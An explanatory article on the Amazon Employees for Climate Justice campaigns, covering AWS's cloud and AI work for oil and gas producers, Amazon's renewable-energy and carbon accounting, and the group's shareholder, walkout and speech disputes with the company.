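# Amazon Employees for Climate Justice on AWS's oil and gas work, Amazon's carbon accounting and data center energy

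## The group and its campaigns from 2018 to 2024

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) is a group of Amazon corporate workers who have organized since late 2018 to press the company to do more about climate change. The group is independent of Amazon's management and is not a union. It has repeatedly called on Amazon to stop building tools for finding and extracting oil and gas, rejected the company's claim to match all its electricity with renewable energy, and objected to its data centers' effects on the power grids that supply them. More recently, the group has made these disputes part of a wider campaign over AI, which it describes as its current focus.

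All three disputes concern Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing, storage and AI services from Amazon's data centers. In 2018, the year the group formed, AWS brought in 12% of Amazon's $232.9 billion in sales but 59% of its $12.4 billion in operating income, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported in *Jeff Bezos expanded Amazon's climate change pledge. His workers want more*. Asking AWS to turn away some business is therefore a much bigger request than asking Amazon to use less packaging.

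The early members were designers, software engineers and program managers, most of them in Seattle. One founder, the program manager Eliza Pan, described how the group began in *Climate-Conscious Tech Workers* (2025), an online discussion hosted by the research institute Data & Society. Pan had tried to get her part of the company to track carbon in its regular reporting, and had joined colleagues who met to talk about climate. Amazon's sustainability staff then turned those meetings into an official program of "sustainability ambassadors", who, Pan said, mostly helped their teams recycle better. Nobody opposed Pan's own projects, but people had no time for them because Amazon measured employees on other things. Pan and a few others concluded that they would have to change senior leaders' priorities, and that internal proposals would not do it.

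This is one side's recollection, seven years later. But Rebecca Sheppard, who worked in air cargo, said much the same at the time. She told the Los Angeles Times (2019), in *Amazon shareholders vote down facial recognition, climate change proposals*, that Amazon encourages big ideas but rarely prioritizes those that do not fit its leaders' top goals.

### The shareholder resolution and the open letter

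Amazon pays many of its corporate staff partly in shares, which gave the group its first way to put pressure on the company. Anyone who had held $2,000 of stock for a year could file a shareholder proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. In November and December 2018, more than a dozen employees filed identical proposals. Activist investors told The New York Times that tech workers had apparently never led a shareholder proposal before, according to *Amazon Employees Praised for Using Shareholder Status to Demand Comprehensive Climate Plan* (Common Dreams, 2018).

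In the resolution, the employees asked the board for a public report on how Amazon was planning for disruptions from climate change and reducing its dependence on fossil fuels. They set no target and named no customer. Amazon printed their supporting statement in its 2019 proxy statement, the document that lists what shareholders will vote on. The supporting statement was mostly a list of business risks: an AWS data center in Sydney that failed in record rain, a tornado that wrecked a Baltimore warehouse and killed two workers, and wildfire smoke over the Seattle headquarters.

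In April 2019 the group went much further, in an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board. The signers asked Amazon to adopt the resolution and to publish a company-wide climate plan built on six principles, which Gizmodo reprinted in *3,500 Amazon Employees Challenge Jeff Bezos to Take Real Action on Climate*:

1. Public goals in line with climate science, covering the whole supply chain: half of 2010 emissions by 2030 and zero by 2050.
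2. A complete move away from fossil fuels, without relying on carbon offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere).
3. Priority for the climate in business decisions, including an end to custom solutions for oil and gas extraction.
4. Pollution cuts first in the most vulnerable communities.
5. Advocacy for climate policy, and no support for politicians who delay it.
6. Fair treatment of all employees, hourly and contract workers included, when extreme weather makes work unsafe.

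The letter started with 3,541 signatures, passed 6,000 within days and ended with over 8,700. Gizmodo's *6,000 Amazon Employees, Including a VP and Directors* put the 6,000 at about a tenth of the corporate workforce. The final count was a little more than 1% of Amazon's whole workforce of some 650,000, but most of those employees did not work in offices, so Gizmodo's comparison is fairer for a group of corporate workers. Neither figure measures how many signers would have taken a greater risk than signing.

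The board agreed with the resolution's aims but advised shareholders to vote against it, arguing that Amazon was already doing what the employees wanted. It cited 53 wind and solar projects, a promise to publish the company's carbon footprint later in 2019, and Shipment Zero, a new goal of making half of all deliveries net-zero carbon by 2030.

AECJ claims some credit for Shipment Zero. Its *Who We Are* says that Amazon "responded" with the new goal after members filed the resolution and circulated the letter. That order is wrong, because Amazon announced Shipment Zero in February 2019, two months before the letter, in which the signers criticize the goal for allowing total emissions to keep rising. The goal could have been a response to the resolution, which Amazon had received about two months before the announcement. Weston Fribley, an engineer who helped organize the filing, told the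 Los Angeles Times "I have no doubt that was because of us", but no one at Amazon has confirmed it.

At the annual meeting on May 22, dozens of employees and shareholders, many of them in white, stood while Emily Cunningham, a user experience designer, presented the proposal. Cunningham asked to address Bezos directly, and the company refused. The proposal lost. GeekWire calculated support for it at 29.75% by Amazon's method, which counts abstentions as votes against, and at nearly 31% with abstentions excluded. The group put support at 41%, excluding Bezos's 16% stake.

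This was a strong result for a proposal that the board opposed. In 2017 a proposal to tie executive pay to sustainability had won less than 5%. The two largest proxy advisers, which advise big investors on how to vote, had both backed the employees. But some of the support had little to do with climate or with AECJ. At the same meeting a request for a report on sexual harassment policy won almost 33%, and requests about hate speech, food waste and pay equity each won more than a quarter. Many investors in 2019 were evidently willing to vote for disclosure on almost any social question. They were much less willing to restrict what Amazon sold, and a proposed ban on selling facial recognition to governments won 2.4%. The employees had chosen the form of request most likely to do well, so the vote does not show how shareholders would have treated the letter's demand about oil and gas.

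### The walkout and the Climate Pledge

On September 9, 2019, the group announced that it would join the Global Climate Strike, a youth-led day of protest set for September 20. Its demands were now sharper and included net-zero emissions by 2030, according to Fortune (2019), which reported that this would be the first walkout at Amazon's headquarters in the company's 25 years. More than 1,700 employees around the world pledged to take part, but it is less clear how many did. The Los Angeles Times reported that hundreds left the Seattle offices, with contingents in cities including New York, Toronto and Dublin, while the group now writes of "thousands".

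The day before the walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a commitment to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, at a press conference in Washington. Amazon had founded it with Global Optimism, an organization led by the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres, and invited other companies to join. Signatories agree to report their emissions regularly, cut them in line with the Paris Agreement, and offset the rest. In the same announcement, *Commits to net zero carbon by 2040 and 100% renewable energy* (2019), Amazon promised 80% renewable energy by 2024 and 100% by 2030, ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans from the manufacturer Rivian, and set aside $100 million for reforestation. It also published its carbon footprint for the first time, reporting 44.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2018.

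AECJ has said ever since that it won the Pledge. On the day of the announcement, its members called it "a huge win" but said it was not enough. Amazon's own explanations leave the group out. In the announcement, Bezos said that Amazon was "done being in the middle of the herd" and that large companies could send a signal to the market. Amazon later told shareholders in a letter that it had wanted to help drive a "positive revolution" in the economy. When asked about the strike at the launch, Bezos called it "totally understandable", according to Digital Commerce 360. The remark was sympathetic but did not say that the strike had led to the Pledge.

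The timing gives the employees' case some support. In April they had complained that Amazon's goal of 100% renewable energy had no date, and in May they had pressed Bezos in person for timelines. Amazon announced dates at a press conference in September, one day before a protest that was bound to embarrass the company. Reporters inferred that the employees' pressure had played a part, and Scientific American called the press conference an apparent attempt to come to terms with the group.

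But Amazon may have chosen the date because a UN climate summit opened in New York the following Monday. The strike's organizers had picked their own day with that summit in mind, and it would have made the week attractive for a climate announcement with or without a walkout. Amazon is also unlikely to have recruited a former UN official as co-founder and arranged an order for 100,000 vans in the ten days after AECJ called on its members to walk out. Amazon had promised in February to publish its carbon footprint, and the board had described it in the proxy statement as the result of a "multi-year project", which would put its start before the group existed.

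So the walkout cannot explain the whole package, though it may have affected the day or tone of the announcement. AECJ's claim is stronger if it credits the entire campaign, which by then had lasted ten months, long enough to influence Amazon's plans. Such influence is plausible, and perhaps even likely for the renewable energy target dates, but without knowing Amazon's internal deliberations in mid-2019, we cannot tell how much of the Pledge the company would have adopted anyway.

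The Pledge did not meet all of the employees' demands. Its deadline was ten years later than the one they had demanded in the walkout, and it allowed the offsets their letter had rejected. Bezos also said on the same day that AWS would keep serving oil and gas companies, and he offered only a "hard look" at donations to politicians who deny climate change.

### Limits on public speech

Amazon requires employees to get approval before they speak publicly about its business, products or customers, including on social media. The company circulated an updated version of this rule in September 2019, one day after AECJ announced the walkout. Members took this as an attempt to intimidate them. Amazon replied that the policy was not new, that other large companies had similar ones, and that the update made approval easier by requiring fewer senior sign-offs (Newcomb, 2020, *Amazon Is on a Collision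 Course With Employee Activists*, Fortune). Cunningham said approval could still take weeks.

That autumn some members told The Washington Post that Amazon should not help companies find and extract oil and gas. Human resources staff and company lawyers questioned several of them, and some received written warnings that Amazon would dismiss them if they spoke out again. Victoria Liang, a software engineer, argued that the rule silenced discussion of publicly available information, since separate policies already protected confidential data. Amazon said it would not let employees "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company" or the colleagues working on these problems.

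The group responded by breaking the rule together. On January 26, 2020, 357 employees published criticisms of Amazon under their full names and job titles (Newcomb, 2020, *More than 350 Amazon employees risk their jobs to speak about climate crisis*). Many of them criticized AWS's work for oil and gas companies. Others brought up warehouse conditions and immigration enforcement (Axios, *Hundreds at Amazon call for company to toughen climate policies*).

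The group's members had limited legal protection against dismissal. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason or none. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organize or speak about wages and unfair labor practices, but criticism of an employer's customers does not fit easily into those categories.

In April 2020 Amazon dismissed Cunningham and Maren Costa, another user experience designer and one of the group's most visible members. By then both were also speaking up for warehouse workers who feared infection in the pandemic, a subject much closer to what the Act covers. Amazon said that they had repeatedly violated internal policies. In April 2021 The New York Times reported that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, had found the dismissals to be unlawful retaliation. Amazon settled that September, before a judge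 could hear the evidence, and agreed to pay their lost wages and post notices telling employees that it may not fire them for organizing. Because the case was settled, there was no ruling on whether Amazon may punish employees for publicly criticizing its climate record.

The names on the 2019 letter were public, but Fortune (2025) reported that the more than 1,000 employees who signed the group's 2025 letter on AI did so anonymously. Pan attributes colleagues' fear mainly to layoffs and, for those on visas, to the political climate.

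### The 2023 walkout and the Unsustainability Report

The group kept campaigning after the dismissals, on pollution around warehouses and on Amazon's response to floods in Pakistan. In May 2023 its members walked out again, protesting both Amazon's climate record and its treatment of employees. The company had laid off thousands of corporate workers and was ordering the rest back to the office three days a week. In 2019 the employees had demanded that Amazon make climate commitments, and now they accused it of breaking them. Pan has said that the Pledge is useful to organizers because colleagues who would hesitate to join a protest will readily agree that a company should keep its word.

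In July 2024 the group set out that accusation at length in *Burns Trust: The Amazon Unsustainability Report*. It is a counterpart to Amazon's annual sustainability report, which in the group's view leaves out missed deadlines, harm to workers and communities, and disputes about how the company counts its emissions. *Burns Trust* covers energy, shipping, products, lobbying and labor conditions, and ends with proposals.

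The group drew on news coverage, journal articles, books, interviews with experts and public figures, and Amazon's own publications. It promised not to leak non-public information and invited Amazon to correct any errors. The group did not explain why it relied on public material, but the events of 2020 suggest it may have wanted to give Amazon no grounds to accuse employees of exposing confidential data, even if they still broke the rule on prior approval. Using public material also lets outsiders check the work.

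Amazon knows what AWS earns from oil and gas companies and how much power each of its data centers draws. The employees had to make estimates without that data, so several of their best-known figures are less precise and depend on assumptions about numbers that Amazon could publish.

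## Selling cloud and AI services to oil and gas companies

Oil companies, like companies in other industries, rent servers and storage from AWS to run ordinary business software. AWS also sells them custom solutions, which are services designed for their industry's tasks, such as finding oil and extracting more of it. AECJ has objected mainly to these custom solutions.

Oil and gas companies can use AWS for seismic processing. Survey crews send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes, which computers turn into a picture of the rock. This can take months on a company's own machines. AWS customers can rent far more computers than they would buy, and AWS has advertised cutting the job to a few days, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Is Aggressively Pursuing Big Oil* (2019). Machine learning then helps companies decide where to drill by predicting, from the records of past wells, which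 new ones will produce the most.

Other products are for fields already in production. In February 2023 AWS agreed with Baker Hughes, one of the largest oilfield services companies, to create Leucipa, a cloud tool that automates the running of existing wells. AWS also hosts the OSDU Data Platform, which stores data about the subsurface in a common format so that different programs can use it.

### How AWS courted the industry

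AWS began a push for oil and gas customers in 2017. In April 2019, the month of the employees' open letter, Gizmodo described internal documents from that push. One, a sales staff presentation called "Positioning for Success in Oil & Gas", had a slide about "long term entrenchment" in the industry. Another, a 2018 database of key accounts, listed dozens of companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Saudi Aramco. The database included both existing customers and companies AWS hoped to win, so a listing does not prove that a company had bought anything.

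A public AWS tip sheet promoted four benefits: "Find Oil Faster", "Recover More Oil", "Reduce the Cost Per Barrel" and "Reduce Risk and Ensure Compliance".

In March 2019 Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS and is now Amazon's chief executive, spoke at CERAWeek, a major annual oil industry conference in Houston. He said that conversations with oil and gas customers had shaped many of AWS's recent products. He also described how Shell was training algorithms on well records, with the eventual goal of using AI "100% to target which wells to go pursue", and called this "a game changer". AECJ quotes the passage in *Burns Trust* without mentioning Shell, which makes the goal appear to be Amazon's own. Jassy was still clearly presenting Shell's project as a model for other oil companies.

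AWS now uses milder language, offering in its 2026 marketing to help energy companies "enhance exploration and production" in the same sentence as connecting renewable power and reducing emissions. But it still sells tools for finding oil, many of which now use AI agents. For its September 2026 energy symposium in Houston, AWS (2026) listed speakers from ExxonMobil, Occidental and Woodside, alongside electric utilities and a nuclear company. The seismic data firm TGS was to explain how it is moving more than 100 petabytes of data to the cloud, partly to "accelerate exploration decisions". Woodside, an Australian producer, was to present a system that combines scattered well and reservoir records so that staff can decide more quickly which new wells to connect to existing facilities. Some sessions had little to do with extraction, such as ExxonMobil's technical session on using AI to check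 suppliers' invoices.

AWS also reaches oil and gas producers through their suppliers. Amazon (2024) announced that SLB, formerly Schlumberger, had agreed to put its leading programs for modeling rock and wells on AWS. SLB now markets them there for carbon storage and geothermal energy as well as for oil and gas. In May 2025 Weatherford, another oilfield services company, chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT.

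### AECJ's argument and its changing demands

AECJ makes its fullest case against this business in *Burns Trust*. The argument starts with a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC found that if existing equipment that burns fossil fuels runs for its expected lifetime, its emissions will exceed what the world can emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. AECJ concludes that nobody should build new fossil fuel infrastructure, including oil wells. It argues that AWS is doing the opposite of what is needed, because its tools make extraction cheaper, which brings more oil to market. AECJ quotes Rajeev Sonthalia, a Schlumberger executive: "As long as you keep cutting the cost of production, you access more barrels." The employees argue that a company that sells such tools cannot credibly call itself a climate leader, even if it brings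 its own emissions to net zero.

The IPCC finding concerns power plants, vehicles and other equipment that burns fuel, so it does not rule out new wells by itself. Old fields decline, and even a shrinking fleet of cars might need oil from new fields. Kelly Trout and colleagues provided more direct support for ruling out new wells in 2022. They found that almost 40% of the fossil fuel in already developed fields and mines would have to stay in the ground for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

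AECJ's demands about Amazon's oil and gas work have changed. In the 2019 letter, employees asked Amazon to end custom solutions for oil and gas extraction, which would still have let oil companies rent ordinary servers. Press summaries were often unclear about that limit. Fortune (2020), for instance, described a demand that Amazon stop working with oil companies that use its technology to locate deposits.

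In 2024 AECJ went further and called on AWS to "halt all partnerships with oil and gas companies". Taken literally, this would also end both joint work on carbon storage and BP's deal to supply AWS data centers in Europe with wind and solar power.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) made the narrowest version of its demand in its 2025 open letter on AI, which asks Amazon to end custom AI solutions "for oil & gas companies to drill more oil faster". That wording would allow ordinary cloud services to continue, and arguably also Leucipa, which gets more oil from existing wells. AECJ may have chosen the wording because the letter was about AI, so the group has not necessarily dropped its broader demand.

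Google had promised almost the same thing five years earlier. In May 2020, when Greenpeace published a report on technology companies' work for the oil industry, Google said that it would not build custom AI to help companies extract oil and gas. It would honor existing contracts and could still sell oil companies general cloud services. AECJ cites Google as a company that has taken steps to "cut off certain fossil fuel companies", but Google gave up a type of work and did not have to drop any customers. The promise is still a useful precedent because it shows that a large cloud provider can separate custom extraction tools from the rest of its business. It probably cost Google little, since the company said that oil and gas customers had brought in about $65 million in 2019, less than 1% of its cloud revenue.

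### Amazon's defense

At the launch of the Climate Pledge, Bezos justified keeping oil companies as customers by saying Amazon would work hard for them as they moved to cleaner fuels, according to Fox Business' *Amazon signs corporate climate pledge to meet Paris agreement* (2019). He said that asking them to make that change "with bad tools is not a good idea", The Verge Today reported.

Jassy gave a longer answer in an interview the next day, recounted in *Bezos’ $10 Billion Climate Pledge Makes No Mention of Amazon’s Climate Impact* (Trattner and Taddonio, 2020). He said that energy companies were spending heavily to move to renewable energy and needed technology to do it. He also said that AWS made them more energy efficient, and that others would take its place if it stopped working with them.

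That October Amazon adopted a formal position, which it repeats in *Our Positions*, that the "energy industry should have access to the same technologies as other industries." It promised to keep providing cloud services to make energy companies' "legacy businesses less carbon intensive" and to speed up their renewable energy businesses. Amazon's European website still carried the statement in July 2026, in a version apparently written around 2020. By November 2026 Amazon's US list of policy priorities had an item on climate change but none on energy customers. AWS was still selling to the industry, so the omission does not suggest a change of policy.

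The principle of equal access is a good reply to the 2024 demand. Oil and gas companies are legal businesses whose products most people still use, and there are reasons to worry about a dominant cloud provider deciding which industries may have modern computing. The principle is a weaker reply to the 2019 and 2025 demands, which would still let oil companies rent the same general services as everyone else. Amazon could answer that it builds specialized tools for other industries, so equal treatment means building them for oil companies too. But it would then have to defend the specific tools, and equal access does not show that helping a company find oil is compatible with Amazon's climate goals.

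Some evidence supports Amazon's claim about cleaner operations. Vice's *Amazon's New Rationale For Working With Big Oil* cites a study commissioned by AWS, which found that AWS's servers were on average 3.6 times as efficient as companies' own data centers. BP was closing two large European data centers and moving their contents to AWS. Oil companies can also use cloud tools to save energy in the field.

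Producing, refining and transporting oil typically causes only about a fifth of its total emissions, and burning it causes most of the rest. If a tool cut emissions from those first three steps by 10%, each barrel's total would fall by about 2%. Burning about 2% more oil would cancel that reduction. AECJ is worried about the number of barrels, which the phrase "less carbon intensive" doesn't cover.

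Jassy's point about competitors is probably Amazon's best argument that a withdrawal would achieve little. Microsoft was pursuing the same customers and announced a partnership with Schlumberger and Chevron in September 2019. If AWS left, many of its customers would presumably switch, perhaps at some cost and delay. But this argument undercuts Bezos's, because if competitors would supply equally good tools, AWS's departure would not leave oil companies to make the transition with bad ones. It also doesn't fully answer AECJ, whose claim is partly about what a self-described climate leader should be willing to sell, whether or not someone else would sell it.

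### Whether the tools lead to more oil

The main factual question is whether these tools increase how much oil the world burns, or only cut waste and change who produces the oil.

Cloud and AI services do seem to help individual oil and gas companies produce more. The consulting firm Rystad Energy expects producers to gain an extra $80 billion a year from digital tools and AI by 2030, compared with 2025, according to JPT. It expects most of the value through 2030 to come from lower costs and higher production, in roughly equal shares. The extra production would come from less downtime and from recovering more of the oil in each field. In an industry survey by the consultancy EY, respondents ranked production and recovery among the most important benefits. More than 60% reported gains of at least 10% when developing and running fields, in areas such as production, capital efficiency and time.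 The companies were assessing tools they had paid for, so their answers may overstate the benefits.

Lower costs can increase oil production further, depending on which costs fall. Cheaper drilling can make a field worth developing when it wasn't before, while cheaper invoice checking makes ExxonMobil more profitable but gives it little reason to drill more.

Extra oil from one company also displaces some oil from others. When supply rises, the price falls a little, so consumers burn more and producers with higher costs pump less. If a 1% change in price changes consumption by *D* percent and production by *S* percent, each additional barrel that producers offer at the old price raises world consumption by *D*/(*D* + *S*) barrels. When *D* and *S* are equal, the increase is half a barrel. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated the increase at about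 0.6 barrels in a 2014 study of the Keystone XL pipeline. It would be lower if OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, cut its own output to keep prices up.

So AECJ is probably right that the tools increase total oil use, but the increase is smaller than the extra output that AWS's customers report. The size of the effect is much less certain. *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Martin 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study suggesting that AI-driven productivity gains at fossil fuel companies will raise global emissions by nearly 5%. Fossil fuels emit roughly 38 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, and even 4.5% of that is about 24 times the 71 million tons that Amazon reported as its entire footprint for 2022. If AWS were responsible for a twentieth of the increase, its share would exceed that footprint.

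This projection, however, covers AI across the industry, and AWS is only one of several suppliers. Any such projection also depends heavily on how much of the productivity gain companies turn into extra output and how much they keep as profit. This one is a reason to take AECJ's concern seriously, but it cannot be used to estimate how much carbon AWS's own sales add.

### Why Amazon's carbon footprint leaves these emissions out

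Amazon's published footprint would not include these emissions, whatever the true number is. Like most companies' footprints, it covers the company's own fuel use, the electricity it buys, and certain emissions by its suppliers and from the use of its products. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most companies follow, requires companies to count the energy their products consume directly. An oil company therefore counts the emissions from burning the oil it sells. AWS counts the electricity its servers use to process a seismic survey, but not the emissions from burning the oil that a customer finds with the results. Campaigners call emissions of this sort "enabled emissions."

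There are sensible reasons for leaving out enabled emissions. Measuring them requires estimating what the customer would have done without the tool, which nobody can observe. A well also has many suppliers, including the drilling contractor and the steelmaker, and each could be said to have enabled the same barrels.

But companies face the same difficulties when they claim that their products prevent emissions, as Amazon does when it says that AWS helps oil companies become less carbon intensive. If Amazon publicizes the emissions its tools may save, it should arguably also estimate those they may add. It could publish both estimates separately from its footprint.

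### How much AWS earns from oil and gas

AECJ estimated in *Burns Trust* that AWS's revenue from oil and gas customers was at least $5 billion from 2020 to 2024. It also estimated that this revenue could reach $9.6 billion in 2025 alone, more than 10% of AWS's total revenue at the time of writing. Both figures draw on a 2020 Barclays report about digital technology in the oil industry. For the five-year figure, AECJ assumed the market had not grown since 2020 and AWS's share of it matched its share of cloud computing in general. AECJ thought both assumptions probably made the estimate too low.

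Five billion dollars from 2020 through 2024 is $1 billion a year, so reaching $9.6 billion in 2025 would mean that AWS's oil and gas revenue grew almost tenfold in a single year, which is not credible. The jump seems to come from the method. AECJ held the market at its starting size through 2024 and then, apparently, switched to a much larger forecast for 2025. If revenue had instead grown at a steady rate from $1 billion in 2020 to $9.6 billion in 2025, the total for the first five years would have been about $15 billion. Either the five-year figure is much too low or the 2025 figure is much too high.

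The second possibility is more likely. AWS has around a third of the cloud market, so a figure of $9.6 billion implies total spending of about $30 billion. That total is not absurd, since Rystad Energy's *Digital and AI in upstream oil and gas* puts producers' digital and AI purchases at around $25 billion in one recent year. But AWS probably doesn't get a third of that spending, because producers' digital budgets also cover specialized software and its installation, much of which other companies supply. To earn $9.6 billion, AWS would need the equivalent of 38% of producers' digital and AI spending. AWS also has other oil and gas customers, such as refiners and pipeline operators, but they would have to be very large buyers to make up the difference.

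Applying the 1% figure from Google's disclosure to AWS gives another rough estimate. Haranas (2026), in *Top 10 AWS News Stories Of 2026 So Far*, calls AWS a $150 billion company, so oil and gas would bring in $1.5 billion a year. AWS has pursued the industry harder than Google did, so its percentage may well be higher. Oil and gas revenue in the low billions of dollars a year looks plausible, which would be valuable to AWS but a small part of its total revenue.

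## Whether Amazon runs on renewable energy

Amazon's carbon footprint includes the electricity the company buys, but not the oil that its cloud customers find. In its sustainability report for 2025, Amazon said it had matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy for the third year in a row. AECJ calls this "creative accounting".

Amazon's data centers draw power from the same grids as their neighbors, including from coal and gas plants, even when Amazon describes its electricity use as "matched" with renewable energy. The dispute is over what a company has to buy, and where and when, before it can fairly say it runs on renewable energy.

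### How certificates lower the total

Once electricity enters a grid, nobody can tell which power plant it came from. Renewable energy certificates (RECs) determine who may claim the renewable electricity. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. It can sell the certificates with the electricity or separately, and those sold separately are called "unbundled". The buyer retires each certificate so that nobody else can use it, and counts one megawatt-hour of its own electricity as renewable.

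The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has two methods for counting emissions from electricity. Under the location-based method, a company multiplies its electricity use at each site by the average emissions rate of the local grid. Under the market-based method, it can count electricity covered by renewable certificates or contracts as having zero emissions. If a company uses 100 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 40 tons. If it retires certificates for 90 of those megawatt-hours, its market-based emissions fall to about 4 tons, whether or not any power plant changes how it operates.

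For 2022, Amazon reported electricity emissions of 2.89 million metric tons by the market-based method. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice found the location-based figure, 12.77 million, in a footnote to the outside verification of Amazon's emissions. Swapping one for the other adds 9.88 million tons and raises Amazon's total for the year from 71.27 million to 81.15 million, or by about 14%. Amazon has since restated its 2022 total as 65.37 million, but the gap between the two methods has kept growing:

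| Year | Market-based (million tons) | Location-based (million tons) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.89 | 12.77 | 9.88 |
| 2023 | 2.79 | 15.67 | 12.88 |
| 2025 | 3.74 | 21.82 | 18.08 |

The later figures, including those for 2023, come from Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that reviews Amazon's numbers and puts the location-based ones in footnotes. Using the location-based figure in its *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for 2025 would raise Amazon's total for that year from 80.85 million tons to 98.93 million, or by 22%. Even this adjustment is incomplete, because suppliers also use electricity. For 2024, the verification firm Apex put Amazon's indirect emissions from its supply chain and other outside sources at 50.3 million tons by the market-based method and 55.1 million by the location-based one.

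AECJ describes the location-based figure as the emissions of Amazon's "actual energy use", which overstates what it measures, because the method uses a grid average and gives a company no special credit for its energy purchases. If Amazon paid for a wind farm next to a data center, and nobody would have built it otherwise, Amazon's location-based emissions would fall only as much as the whole grid's average did. The market-based method, by contrast, can give too much credit for a purchase. Mark Butcher, a consultant on sustainable computing, wrote on LinkedIn that companies should report both figures, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud sustainability*.

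Amazon calculates its 100% figure by a third method. According to its *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025), the company adds the output of renewable projects it has "enabled" to the renewable electricity already in its local grids, then divides the sum by its total use. It does this once a year for the whole world, so extra wind power in one country can make up for a shortage in another. In a footnote for 2022, Amazon called the percentage "a custom calculation".

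Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's market-based method, a renewable energy certificate generally counts only within the market that issued it, such as North America or Europe. This probably explains how Amazon could report 100% renewable electricity and 3.74 million tons of electricity emissions in the same year. Amazon's electricity therefore had emissions even under rules that AECJ considers too loose.

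Counting renewables already in the grid can also lead to double counting. Some wind farms on a local grid have sold their certificates to other companies, so if Amazon uses the grid's ordinary fuel mix, it can count electricity that those companies also claim. Amazon's method allows figures adjusted to remove such claims, but it also allows unadjusted ones.

### AECJ's three tests

In *Burns Trust*, AECJ argues that a certificate reliably cuts emissions only if it meets three conditions. The purchase must lead to renewable generation that would not have happened anyway (additionality). The electricity must come from a grid that serves the buyer, and the generator must produce it in the same hour the buyer uses power.

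Unbundled certificates do badly on additionality because they are so cheap. AECJ cites a price as low as $0.35 per megawatt-hour, at which Amazon could have covered all 38.7 million megawatt-hours it used in 2022 for less than $14 million. Such a small payment will hardly affect a developer's decision whether to build a solar farm. Certificates made more sense when the idea took shape, because renewable power then cost much more than fossil power and its producers needed extra income, according to Accounting Today's *Carbon accounting obscure AI's footprint*. By contrast, a long-term contract to buy a project's electricity can help the developer borrow the money to build it.

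In a 2023 filing with CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data, Amazon disclosed that 68% of its certificates were unbundled. AECJ concludes that these certificates "do not fund any new renewable energy infrastructure". That is a reasonable description of the certificates themselves, but Amazon says it buys many of them while it waits for new projects to open. The 68% is also a share of certificates, so it does not mean that 68% of Amazon's electricity lacked new renewable supply.

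AECJ compared late-2023 maps of AWS data centers, Amazon's renewable projects and regional grids to see whether the projects were on the same grids as the data centers. It estimated that 15 of the 29 AWS regions (clusters of data centers that each serve one area) operating in 2022 probably had no Amazon project on their grid. Projects opened or planned by late 2023 reduced that number to eight. But only 49% of project output in 2022 was on a grid with an AWS data center, and planned projects would lower that share to 42%. AECJ says that Amazon was therefore "moving in the wrong direction", but its own numbers are more mixed. Amazon was adding projects on the grids of more AWS regions, although most of its new capacity was on grids without an AWS data center.

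Amazon has since filled some of the gaps. AECJ had listed Germany and South Korea among the places without projects, but by January 2026 Amazon counted 13 projects in Germany, with 1,241 megawatts of capacity, and one in South Korea, with 60 megawatts. In Saudi Arabia, where Amazon announced $5.3 billion of data centers in 2024, it listed one 2-megawatt project. That is too little to run a cluster of large data centers, and oil and gas supplied all of the country's electricity in 2022.

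Amazon has not published hourly figures, so the hourly test can hardly be applied to it. AECJ uses Google as a stand-in. Google buys enough renewable electricity to match its annual use, but its hourly data show that its data centers rely on fossil power at times when wind and solar output is low. Google reported that about two-thirds of its electricity in 2024 was carbon-free when counted by the hour. Amazon's share could be higher or lower, but a portfolio made up mostly of solar and wind farms is unlikely to cover every hour.

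### The 22% estimate

AECJ's best-known figure is that Amazon's American data centers get only 22% of their power from renewable sources. The group averaged the states' electricity mixes, weighting each state by its number of Amazon data centers. It compared the result with Amazon's claim at the time of 90% renewable energy.

The estimate is rough because it counts buildings, which gives a small, old site as much weight as a new one that uses many times the power. The true share, which only Amazon has the data to calculate, is below 22% if its largest sites are in states with little renewable power, and higher if they are in windy or sunny states.

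The other 78% also includes some nuclear power, which emits no carbon dioxide during generation but does not count as renewable, though readers can easily take it all to be fossil power. Dominion Energy, which supplies much of Amazon's largest cluster in Northern Virginia, generated 60% of its power from fossil fuels and 1.5% from renewables in 2023, with most of the rest from nuclear. Data Center Dynamics applied the 22% figure too broadly, reporting it as the renewable share of power used by "the company's data centers", although AECJ's estimate covered only the American ones.

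Renewables supplied between a fifth and a quarter of American electricity in 2022, so AECJ's 22% figure in effect means that Amazon's data centers are on grids about as renewable as the national average. The figure shows that "100% renewable" does not describe the power reaching the servers. It cannot show whether Amazon's purchases have made any grid cleaner, because a company that bought no renewable energy would get the same 22% in the same places.

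### Amazon's defense

Amazon's strongest evidence is how much carbon-free energy it has bought. By January 2026 it had backed 712 carbon-free projects in 30 countries, with 42 gigawatts of capacity, and it says it has been one of the largest corporate buyers of renewable energy for six years in a row. AECJ itself calls the amount "genuinely impressive". Amazon expects these projects to avoid 48 million tons of emissions a year once all are running, more than twice its location-based electricity emissions for 2025. But that estimate depends on how many of the projects would have gone ahead without Amazon. It also includes nuclear power, and a contract with an existing reactor avoids emissions only if the reactor would otherwise have closed or cut its output.

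Amazon replied to *Burns Trust* in a statement that Data Center Dynamics and Computer Weekly printed. Without identifying an error, the company said its own report had "the correct data, transparent published methodologies and third-party assurance", and that AECJ's had "incorrect findings and assumptions", probably because the group relied on outside data.

In a separate review of Amazon's 100% figure for 2025, Ernst & Young found no reason to make material changes to it. The firm checked whether Amazon had followed its own formula. Its opinion does not cover whether the formula is a good one, and AECJ objects mainly to the formula.

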